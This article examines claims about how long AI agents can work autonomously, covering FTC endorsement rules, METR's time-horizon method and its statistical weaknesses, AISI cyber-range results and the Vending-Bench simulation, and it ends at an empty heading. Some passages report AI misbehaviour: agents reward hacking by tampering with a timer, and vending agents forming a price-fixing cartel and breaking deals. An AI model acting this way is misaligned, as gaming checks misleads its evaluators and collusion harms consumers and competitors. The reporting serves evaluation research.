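Sellers of products such as diet aids and heat pumps have long quoted their happiest customers, and US regulators have worked out in some detail when this misleads people. The main text is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which explains how the agency applies the law against deceptive advertising. The Guides are not regulations, but an advertiser who ignores them risks a case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices.

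A customer's opinion becomes an endorsement once the seller uses it in advertising, whether the customer is a person or a company. When an endorsement concerns a key attribute of the product, the FTC assumes that people will take the endorser's experience as typical. The seller should then have evidence that it is typical, or else clearly disclose what customers can generally expect.

In one of the FTC's examples, three customers in an advertisement say that a heat pump cut their monthly bills by $100, $125 and $150, but fewer than 20% of buyers save $100 or more. Adding "Results not typical" isn't enough, because when the FTC tested such disclaimers in another context, people still took the results as typical. The seller should give the typical saving, such as "the average homeowner saves $35 per month".

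Some of the other examples also apply to run lengths. In one, users of a weight-loss product lose 15 pounds on average, but the median user loses eight. Advertising the 15 is misleading because a few extreme cases have pulled up the average. A few day-long runs would do the same to an average run length. In another example, a diet program gives the typical result for people who stick with it for six months, but only a fifth of those who start do so. A developer that published the average length of only its successful runs would be making the same mistake.

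Run length is a key attribute in Ward's comment, and Anthropic published no typical figure alongside it. A similar advertisement for a household product would probably need a typical figure. For an AI agent, the disclosure might say, using invented numbers, that half of early customers' unattended runs lasted less than 40 minutes and that customers kept the code from 70% of the runs. But the FTC judges each advertisement on its own facts, and Anthropic could argue that professional engineers don't read a launch-day comment as a promise.

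A testimonial is also less misleading if it describes the circumstances. The FTC accepts one from someone who lost 110 pounds if the advertisement explains that they ate only raw vegetables and exercised six hours a day, since readers can see how exceptional the case is. The Rakuten case study comes closer to this standard than Ward's comment because it describes the job and mentions the guidance the model received.

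The FTC also expects sellers to disclose certain relationships with endorsers. The FTC's *Disclosure of material connections* (2025) covers connections that might affect how much weight people give an endorsement and that they wouldn't reasonably expect. The FTC's plainer guidance sets the threshold at a connection that a significant minority of consumers wouldn't expect. Anthropic presents its endorsers as customers, and most business readers would guess that a company building on Claude has an interest in praising it. They might not guess that a customer had received a discount, free usage or an investment. Anthropic's announcements don't mention any such arrangement with iGent or Rakuten, and there is no particular reason to suspect one.

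The same general law covers edited demonstrations. When an advertisement claims to show a product working, the FTC requires the images to represent truthfully what the product can do. OpenAI's caption disclosing that it trimmed and sped up its video helps meet this requirement, provided that the cuts didn't hide a failure or a person stepping in to help.

The FTC can act on misleading claims about long-running agents even though most buyers are businesses. Mondaq's *The FTC Thinks B2B Customers Are Consumers* explains that Section 5 has no express limit on who counts as a consumer, and that the agency relies on this to protect business customers too. The FTC's newer and tougher rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, is less relevant. It allows courts to impose civil penalties for knowing violations, but it targets fake or false testimonials, and FTC staff say in their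 answers to businesses' questions that its testimonial provisions don't cover endorsements by companies. A chief executive's comment on a company's behalf therefore probably falls under the older Guides alone.

The FTC has brought cases over the performance of AI products. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC's investigation found it was 53% accurate, the law firm Benesch reported. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, the company had trained the tool almost entirely on academic writing. Workado paid no fine, but the final order bars it from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers and file compliance reports for four years.

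The FTC also charged Air AI with misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses about earnings, refunds and the performance of its services. In the 2026 settlement, Air AI accepted an $18 million judgment and a ban on marketing business opportunities. CFO Dive reported that the company's operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC under the current administration has taken a "dual approach", cutting back on enforcement over what AI products can do while still pursuing companies that make false statements about it. But neither Workado nor Air AI is much like a developer that truthfully reports one unusually long run, and neither case concerned how long an agent can work. Enforcement probably won't lead developers to publish typical run lengths on release pages soon, so buyers will have to ask for them.

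### What a testimonial can establish

A testimonial that names the customer and describes the task is still decent evidence that something is possible. Kenta Naruse put his name to the Rakuten run, identified the library he was working on and had a reference method to compare the results with. His colleagues could also have contradicted him. Unless his account is false, Claude Code could complete at least one demanding job in a single seven-hour run in 2025.

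How much more we can learn from the run depends on how many times Rakuten tried. Suppose we want to know whether the model succeeds at such jobs 50% of the time or only 10%. If Rakuten made one attempt and would have reported the result either way, a success is useful evidence, because it is five times as likely at the 50% rate. If the success was the best of 50 attempts, it barely helps us distinguish the two rates. A model with a 10% success rate would succeed at least once in 50 tries 99.5% of the time, and even a model with a 2% rate would do so 64% of the time. The case study describes a single run, but Anthropic would hardly have written it if the run had failed.

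Ward's comment is weaker evidence than Rakuten's because it doesn't name a task, so it isn't clear what Ward is claiming is possible. For the 30-hour chat app, Field described the task, but no customer vouched for the result.

Some readers only need to know what a model can do. Someone assessing whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack should worry about a model that succeeds once in 50 tries, because an attacker can try 50 times. But a company that wants an agent to take over its overnight maintenance work needs to know how often the model succeeds. It would learn more from ten consecutive runs on its own code, including the failures, than from all 13 comments on Anthropic's page.

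## How do independent evaluators measure the length of task a model can complete?

METR chooses the tasks in advance, gives the model several attempts at each, and counts both failures and successes. From about a thousand runs, it estimates the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. That length is the model's 50% time horizon.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a revised version of METR's original paper. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but METR still rated the difficulty of tasks by how long people took to complete them.

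### Choosing the tasks

The original test had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person between one second and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, almost all from a collection called HCAST, were software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems lasting eight hours each. The January 2026 version, which METR described in *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take people at least eight hours, up from 14.

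For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person about nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a trading-strategy testing program 30-fold by writing custom code for a graphics processor takes eight hours. Kwa and colleagues think that tasks start to resemble standalone paid projects at around an hour.

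Each task comes with written instructions, any files needed to start, and a program that scores the result. METR confirmed that every task in the original set was doable from the instructions by having at least one person complete it. It keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train models on them, by accident or on purpose. Each task must be one connected piece of work, so a thousand short maths problems don't count as a long task.

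This design makes the test fair, because neither the agent nor the person needs to know the company or its code. But it makes the tasks tidier than most paid work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. They found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

### Timing people

METR hires software engineers, machine learning specialists and security professionals, who average about five years' experience, and asks them to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. For the original test, METR used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

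People succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR sets a task's length by taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. For two people, this means multiplying their times and taking the square root. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, compared with two and a half using an ordinary average. The geometric mean suits this data because people's speeds tend to differ by multiples, and it stops one very slow worker from dominating the result.

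Leaving out failed human attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for these attempts raised models' time horizons by 28–47%.

The total hours also make the human data look more extensive than it is. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and for 29% of the 228 tasks it had no valid measurement and had to use an expert's estimate.

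METR treats RE-Bench differently because people can keep improving their results on its seven tasks indefinitely. METR assigns each task a length of eight hours, and an agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### Running the agent

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a scaffold for it. The options include Claude Code, Codex, and simpler scaffolds that METR and others have built for testing. The practice tasks are separate from the real test because adjusting the scaffold until the model passed the test tasks would inflate its score.

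The scaffold seems to matter less here than it does for long runs. For the January 2026 version, METR replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AISI. METR ran five models on the same tasks under both. Some estimated horizons rose and some fell, but by about a third at most, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. However, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, so a scaffold can suit one model better than another.

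In the main test, METR runs the agent six times on each task, with a limit on tokens and time. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs. Each run starts afresh, so an agent can't learn from an earlier attempt. METR says the runs should take about a day, but that broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and checking stretch the process to at least one or two weeks.

One check is whether the agent had enough tokens. An agent that failed because it ran out may still have been capable of the task, as AISI's tests with larger budgets showed.

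METR also looks for reward hacking, or satisfying a test's scoring rule without doing the intended work. An agent asked to speed up a program might tamper with the timer instead. Without a check, METR would credit that agent with a success on an eight-hour task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

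### From success rates to a horizon

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of the model's successes and failures. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* · log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the values of *h* and *b* that best match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is 50%, whatever the slope.

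Because the formula uses a logarithm, every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−*b*), whether the increase is from five minutes to ten minutes or from five hours to ten hours. With a slope of 0.7, each doubling almost exactly halves the odds.

A model with a slope of 0.7 and a two-hour horizon, about what METR estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.5, has even odds (50%) of completing a two-hour task. Its odds of success are two to one (67%) on a one-hour task and four to one (80%) on a half-hour task, so its 80% horizon is about 30 minutes.

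For a task that takes a person 30 hours, log₂(2/30) is about −3.91. Multiplying by 0.7 gives −2.73, and the success probability comes out at 1 / (1 + exp(2.73)), or about 6%. So a two-hour horizon doesn't rule out success on a much longer task. A developer that tried 50 different 30-hour tasks would expect about three successes, any of which would make a good announcement. (These are 30 hours of human work, not the 30 hours of clock time that Anthropic reported.)

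The same formula applies to newer models. In November 2026, METR found that frontier models could complete tasks of about 40 hours. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same slope would have an 80% horizon of about ten hours and would complete the 30-hour task 57% of the time.

The slope varies between models. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of four matches the slope of 0.7 used here. A ratio of six gives a slope of about 0.54, so the model with a two-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 20 minutes and an 11% chance of completing the 30-hour task. For the same 50% horizon, a flatter curve means the model is less reliable on shorter tasks but more likely to complete longer ones.

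METR adjusts the fit so that groups of similar tasks don't dominate it. For example, HCAST contains several tasks about making crosswords of different sizes, and a model that can do one can probably do the others. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its group, so a group of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that a model always completes the same half of them, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR says the reality is somewhere between the two. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So if a company's two-hour jobs are all alike, the model might complete nearly all of them or hardly any.

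METR calculates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data at random many times to see how much the result varies. Each time, it draws groups of tasks, then tasks within those groups, then runs of those tasks, allowing repeats at each stage, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval. METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is one such interval, and its upper end is more than four times its lower end.

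The intervals are wide mainly because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models. A suite with a few more easy two-hour tasks would have given every model a longer horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend across models than in any single model's horizon.

### How far the answer depends on the curve

METR chose the logistic curve because it fits reasonably well, but other curves fit too, and their estimates can differ widely away from the 50% point. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. One reason to expect this is that a task may require a series of steps, and failing any of them could end the attempt.

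On this model, success declines like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

success probability = 0.5^(*t* / *h*)

Under the half-life model, a two-hour 50% horizon gives an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes, close to the logistic curve's 30 minutes. But a 30-hour task lasts fifteen half-lives, so the chance of completing it is 0.5^15, or about 0.003%. That is roughly 2,000 times lower than the logistic curve's 6%, even though the 50% horizon is the same.

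Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton (2026), who fitted a more flexible curve called a Weibull distribution. The curve has an extra parameter, *k*, which equals 1 if the risk of failure is constant and is below 1 if the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, and usually around 0.6. One plausible explanation is that an agent still on track after the first hour is probably working on a task that suits it.

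The table compares the three curves for a model with a two-hour horizon. The Weibull column uses the formula 0.5^((*t* / *h*)^0.6).

| Human time for the task | Logistic, slope 0.7 | Constant failure rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 92% | 82% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 71% | 63% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% | 35% |
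| 8 hours | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| 30 hours | 6% | 0.003% | 3% |

Hamilton's result makes a few per cent chance of completing the 30-hour task more believable than a 0.003% chance, but the higher figure is still an extrapolation. METR's suite at the time had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length, so the curve's estimates for the longest tasks depend heavily on its assumed shape.

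The human data gave a *k* of about 0.37, lower than for the AI agents. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. If both had a two-hour horizon, the person would have a 15% chance of completing the 30-hour task, compared with 3% for the agent.

The curves also differ on how long tasks can be if the model is to succeed 99% of the time. For the model in the table, the limit is about 76 seconds on the logistic curve and about six seconds on the Weibull. Ord found an even larger gap with Hamilton's fitted curves, where the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before any data were considered, but concluded that nobody knows which is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".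 METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Even the 50% and 80% figures depend somewhat on the curve. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR explained that the logistic curve is very sensitive to how models perform on very easy tasks. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Changes of that size would cut the 50% horizon of the model in the example from two hours to 78 minutes and raise its 80% horizon from 30 minutes to an hour.

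Hamilton's objection to the logistic curve helps explain this. The curve has failures nearly disappearing on short enough tasks, but even the best models make occasional random errors. If a model fails a few trivial tasks, the curve can fit those failures only by flattening everywhere, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They re-estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Progress from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves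 were also better than METR's method at predicting results not used in the fitting.

### Whose two hours?

A time horizon measures human work, not how long an agent can act alone, and its formula doesn't include the agent's running time. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate.

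According to METR, agents are fast largely because they take fewer steps, since they can often write a piece of code in one go and need to look up less. METR doesn't publish agents' times because they vary greatly with the setup and the company running the model.

METR timed skilled people who had never seen the project before, so it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the code could be much faster.

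Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix a small set of real issues in METR's own software. AI agents' performance was consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If that ratio held elsewhere, a model with a two-hour horizon would have an even chance of completing jobs that take an experienced maintainer only about 7 to 24 minutes.

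A manager deciding what to delegate to a model will overestimate its chances if they compare its published horizon with the most experienced engineer's estimate of how long the job would take. A freelancer's time estimate would be a better guide. But the test involved few tasks in one organisation's code, so the size of the gap could be quite different for another team.

The choice of whose working time is used to measure task length can also affect how fast models appear to improve. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, which comes with estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may understate how long contractors would need for the easier tasks,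 which would make older models' horizons look too short and the growth since then too fast.

### Other kinds of work

A horizon measured on software tasks doesn't carry over to other work. METR reports in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that horizons also grew exponentially in other domains, but from different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizons in two domains differed by two orders of magnitude, the longer could be two hours and the shorter 72 seconds.

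The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model when people and models have very different strengths. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples of areas where some tasks are quick for people but beyond AI. Other tasks would take a person an extremely long time but are quick for AI. A single time horizon covering all of these would mostly reflect which tasks the evaluator chose.

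Work that a program can't score is also hard to measure. In its November 2026 update, METR found models still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's figure is more useful to a company that wants an agent to fix failing tests than to one that wants it to choose next year's product strategy.

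### Cybersecurity horizons

AISI applies the same idea to cybersecurity in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Its agents have to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained target systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one, and gives each agent a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task.

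Under those conditions, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. METR estimated a 50% horizon of two hours for the same model. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly 20 to 30 minutes on METR's tasks. The two results are fairly close, considering that the tasks, token limits and people timed were all different.

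AISI's estimates also show how quickly the trend can change. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software results. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend, and AISI didn't know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

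AISI could no longer measure the horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 properly because its longest tasks were too easy for them. If a model never fails them, an evaluator can't find the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

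AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent must attack over many steps. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The ranges had no active defenders and the agents started with access to the network, so real targets could be much harder.

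The results from the ranges don't give a time horizon, but they are easier to interpret than a developer's record run because AISI reports attempts as well as successes and tests every model on the same network. Ten attempts is still a small sample, though. A model with a true success rate of 40% would succeed in six or more of them about one time in six.

### A year of running a vending machine

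Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has a test called Vending-Bench 2 in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent has to manage stock, prices, daily fees and negotiations with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The history of a run is many millions of tokens long, far more than fits in a context window of one million. The headline score is an average over five runs.

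This test comes closer than METR's to measuring what developers mean by sustained focus. If an agent forgets an order or loses track of its cash, the mistake hurts its results months later in the simulation. But the simulated year passes as quickly as the agent makes its decisions, so it doesn't measure run length or task length. The score is an amount of money, which can't be converted into hours of human work.

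Scores rose quickly in 2026. In February, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500. In August, Andon Labs published results from a competitive version, in which three models ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the February ones, because each agent's income also depended on what its rivals charged.

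An agent can also raise its balance by doing things that would get a real business into legal trouble. In the August test, the agents began coordinating their prices once they learned that they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 4.6 had already formed a price-fixing cartel in an earlier competitive test. The final balance doesn't separate income earned this way from the proceeds of good planning, so it isn't purely a measure of competence.

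## How far can the independent figures be trusted?

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours. In March, it corrected a mistake in its analysis and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's software mistakenly penalised steep curves when it fitted a model's results. Statisticians often use such penalties to avoid fitting noise, but here the penalty made every curve slightly too flat. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks, so a flatter curve fell to 50% success only at a longer task length. METR found that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

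The width of the confidence interval is a bigger problem than the mistake. Its upper end is more than twelve times its lower end, so the true horizon could be less than a working day or more than a working week. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, still discounted the 12-hour figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* because the suite has few very long tasks and many of their human completion times are guesses.

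A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. METR has published about 15% of its tasks and asked that nobody train on them. Excluding these tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it reduces Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of this drop to the research problems in RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in nearly all. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimisation problems.

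In another check, METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because failures on easy tasks no longer flattened the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Since better performance can lower the headline 50% figure, that figure is not reliable to the nearest hour.

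### Running out of hard tasks

In May 2026 METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long. METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

This is saturation, which happens when a test's tasks are too easy to tell the strongest models apart. It had been developing for months. Cotra reported in March that Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and had solved four of them reliably. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

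Running each task six times helps only to a limited extent, because a model's runs on the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Running five long tasks six times each therefore provides little more information than running each once.

Suppose one model can do half of all 16-hour tasks and another can do 70%, and each model either always or never succeeds on a given task. On five such tasks, the weaker model would match or beat the stronger one about 36% of the time. An evaluator would need many more tasks to tell the models apart, and timing each task might take several people several days.

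The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely, but the two models are easier to rank than the overlap suggests. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and both models were tested on the same ones. We can therefore be more confident that Mythos Preview is the stronger model than we can be that its horizon is 16 hours and not 30.

### The November 2026 update

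METR responded with a set of much longer tasks, TH2, in an update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was among the models that could complete tasks about a working week long, according to Faisal. The length of tasks that the best models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year.

These results fit the earlier ones fairly well. GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. A horizon that started at 12 hours and doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 46 hours in that time, close to a working week. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the same calculation could give anything from 20 hours to over 250, so this is a weak test.

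The main weakness of the new tasks is that most of their human times are estimates. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task would be slow and expensive, and some of the experts would fail to finish. METR had checked its earlier estimates on tasks that people later completed, and 80% were within a factor of four of the measured time. With an error of that size, a task estimated at 40 hours could take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Random errors partly cancel across many tasks, but the results would still be skewed if the estimates tended to be too high or too low.

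A shared error could also distort the growth rate that readers calculate by comparing results from the two suites. Going from 12 hours to 40 in seven months implies a doubling time of about four months. If METR's staff overestimated the length of the new tasks by a factor of two, the true horizon would be 20 hours and the doubling time nine and a half months. If they underestimated it by the same factor, the doubling time would be two and a half months.

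Nguyen and Fithian had raised a related problem a month earlier. They saw no prior reason to expect the roughly steady link between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are to continue beyond the old suite's 30-hour limit. Difficulty might rise sharply for very long tasks, or it might level off, in which case horizons would shoot up even if the models changed little.

Cotra gave a reason to expect difficulty to level off as tasks get longer. A month-long project is much easier to split up than a one-hour debugging job, and a team would probably finish it faster with a design document and separate tickets. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work fully, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two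 months. A colleague at METR suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would discount work that many people can do at once.

The models did much worse on the new tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reported that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

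The models are improving at this kind of work, too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". It's unclear how that rating fits with the verdict that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being one a researcher would choose to run.

The judgement tasks are too few to establish a trend. Matt Putz of METR said that such tasks were "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", according to Faisal. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and told reporters he wasn't surprised by the results. One plausible explanation for the gap is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A program can check code and mathematics automatically, but the value of a research direction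 may take months to become clear.

Epoch AI, a research group that also runs benchmarks, found something similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A model can therefore have a horizon of about a week on METR's software tasks and still do unsatisfactory office work.

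### Why the trend is firmer than the level

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from one or two people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis in November carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. It found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

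An error that affects every task equally doesn't change the growth rate, because it cancels out. If the people METR timed took 2.3 times as long on every task as the professionals we care about, two models with published horizons of two hours and 12 hours would have true horizons of 52 minutes and 5.2 hours, and the second would still be six times the first.

An error in recorded task times distorts the measured growth in horizons if it changes with task length. This could have happened if METR's best workers took on the hardest tasks. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short ones, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether this happened, and asked METR for the data.

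Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time mainly affects the horizons of GPT-4-era models, some of which moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves and METR's nearly coincide. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore rank models well and show roughly how far apart they are, even where its time estimates are wrong.

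Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that measures of AI capability, unlike temperature in degrees Celsius, have no unit that always represents the same amount. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore need not be equal gains in ability. Task length could double at a steady rate while growth in ability speeds up, slows down or stays constant.

The trend also describes the past better than it predicts the future. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's data. The models fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Cotra's forecasts show that prediction is hard even for an insider. In January, Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March the guess was over 100 hours. The working week that METR reported in November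 is at the top of the January range and well below the March guess.

The 80% horizons deserve less confidence than the 50% ones. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit a model's results on easy and hard tasks separately. METR acknowledged that a model can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon by getting better at tasks it usually fails. It kept the simple curve partly to make the method easy to understand, and partly because the 80% figure began as something of an afterthought. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. This uncertainty matters because a company that needs dependable work cares more about the 80% horizons than the 50% ones.

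### Are the tasks too tidy?

The best-known criticism of METR's chart is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer in January 2026. Witkin argued that the tasks were unrealistic and the human baselines weak, so the chart couldn't support the common claim that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, or extrapolations to very capable AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, had called METR's test the best available benchmark for such extrapolations.

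METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work and says its human times probably overestimate how long professionals would need in their own jobs. But it doesn't accept that the growth is an artefact of its task suite, because it also found exponential growth on benchmarks from other domains.

Witkin replied that agreement between flawed benchmarks proves little. In comments published by Transformer, he said that many of the other benchmarks also relied on unrealistic tasks and guesses about how long tasks take humans, and that AI companies were aggressively training their models to do well on all of them.

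Outsiders cannot easily test the charge that developers tune their models for benchmarks. If developers had trained on METR's published tasks, their models should do noticeably better when METR includes those tasks. Most don't. The exception is Opus 4.6, and Anthropic denied training it on them. But a developer can also train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble METR's without using the originals. The model would really be better at tasks of that kind, but not necessarily as good at others.

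Witkin and METR are partly arguing about different claims. The results from other benchmarks are decent evidence that models are improving quickly at many tasks a program can score. They are much weaker evidence about whether models can replace knowledge workers, since most jobs include work that no program can score. METR's new judgement tasks are a better response to Witkin than the comparison across benchmarks. So far, their results support him on the gap between tidy and messy work.

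The same caution applies to every horizon of this kind. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used METR's method on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by programming. It concluded that the resulting horizons depended on the human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts, rather than being fixed for each model.

### When passing the tests isn't enough

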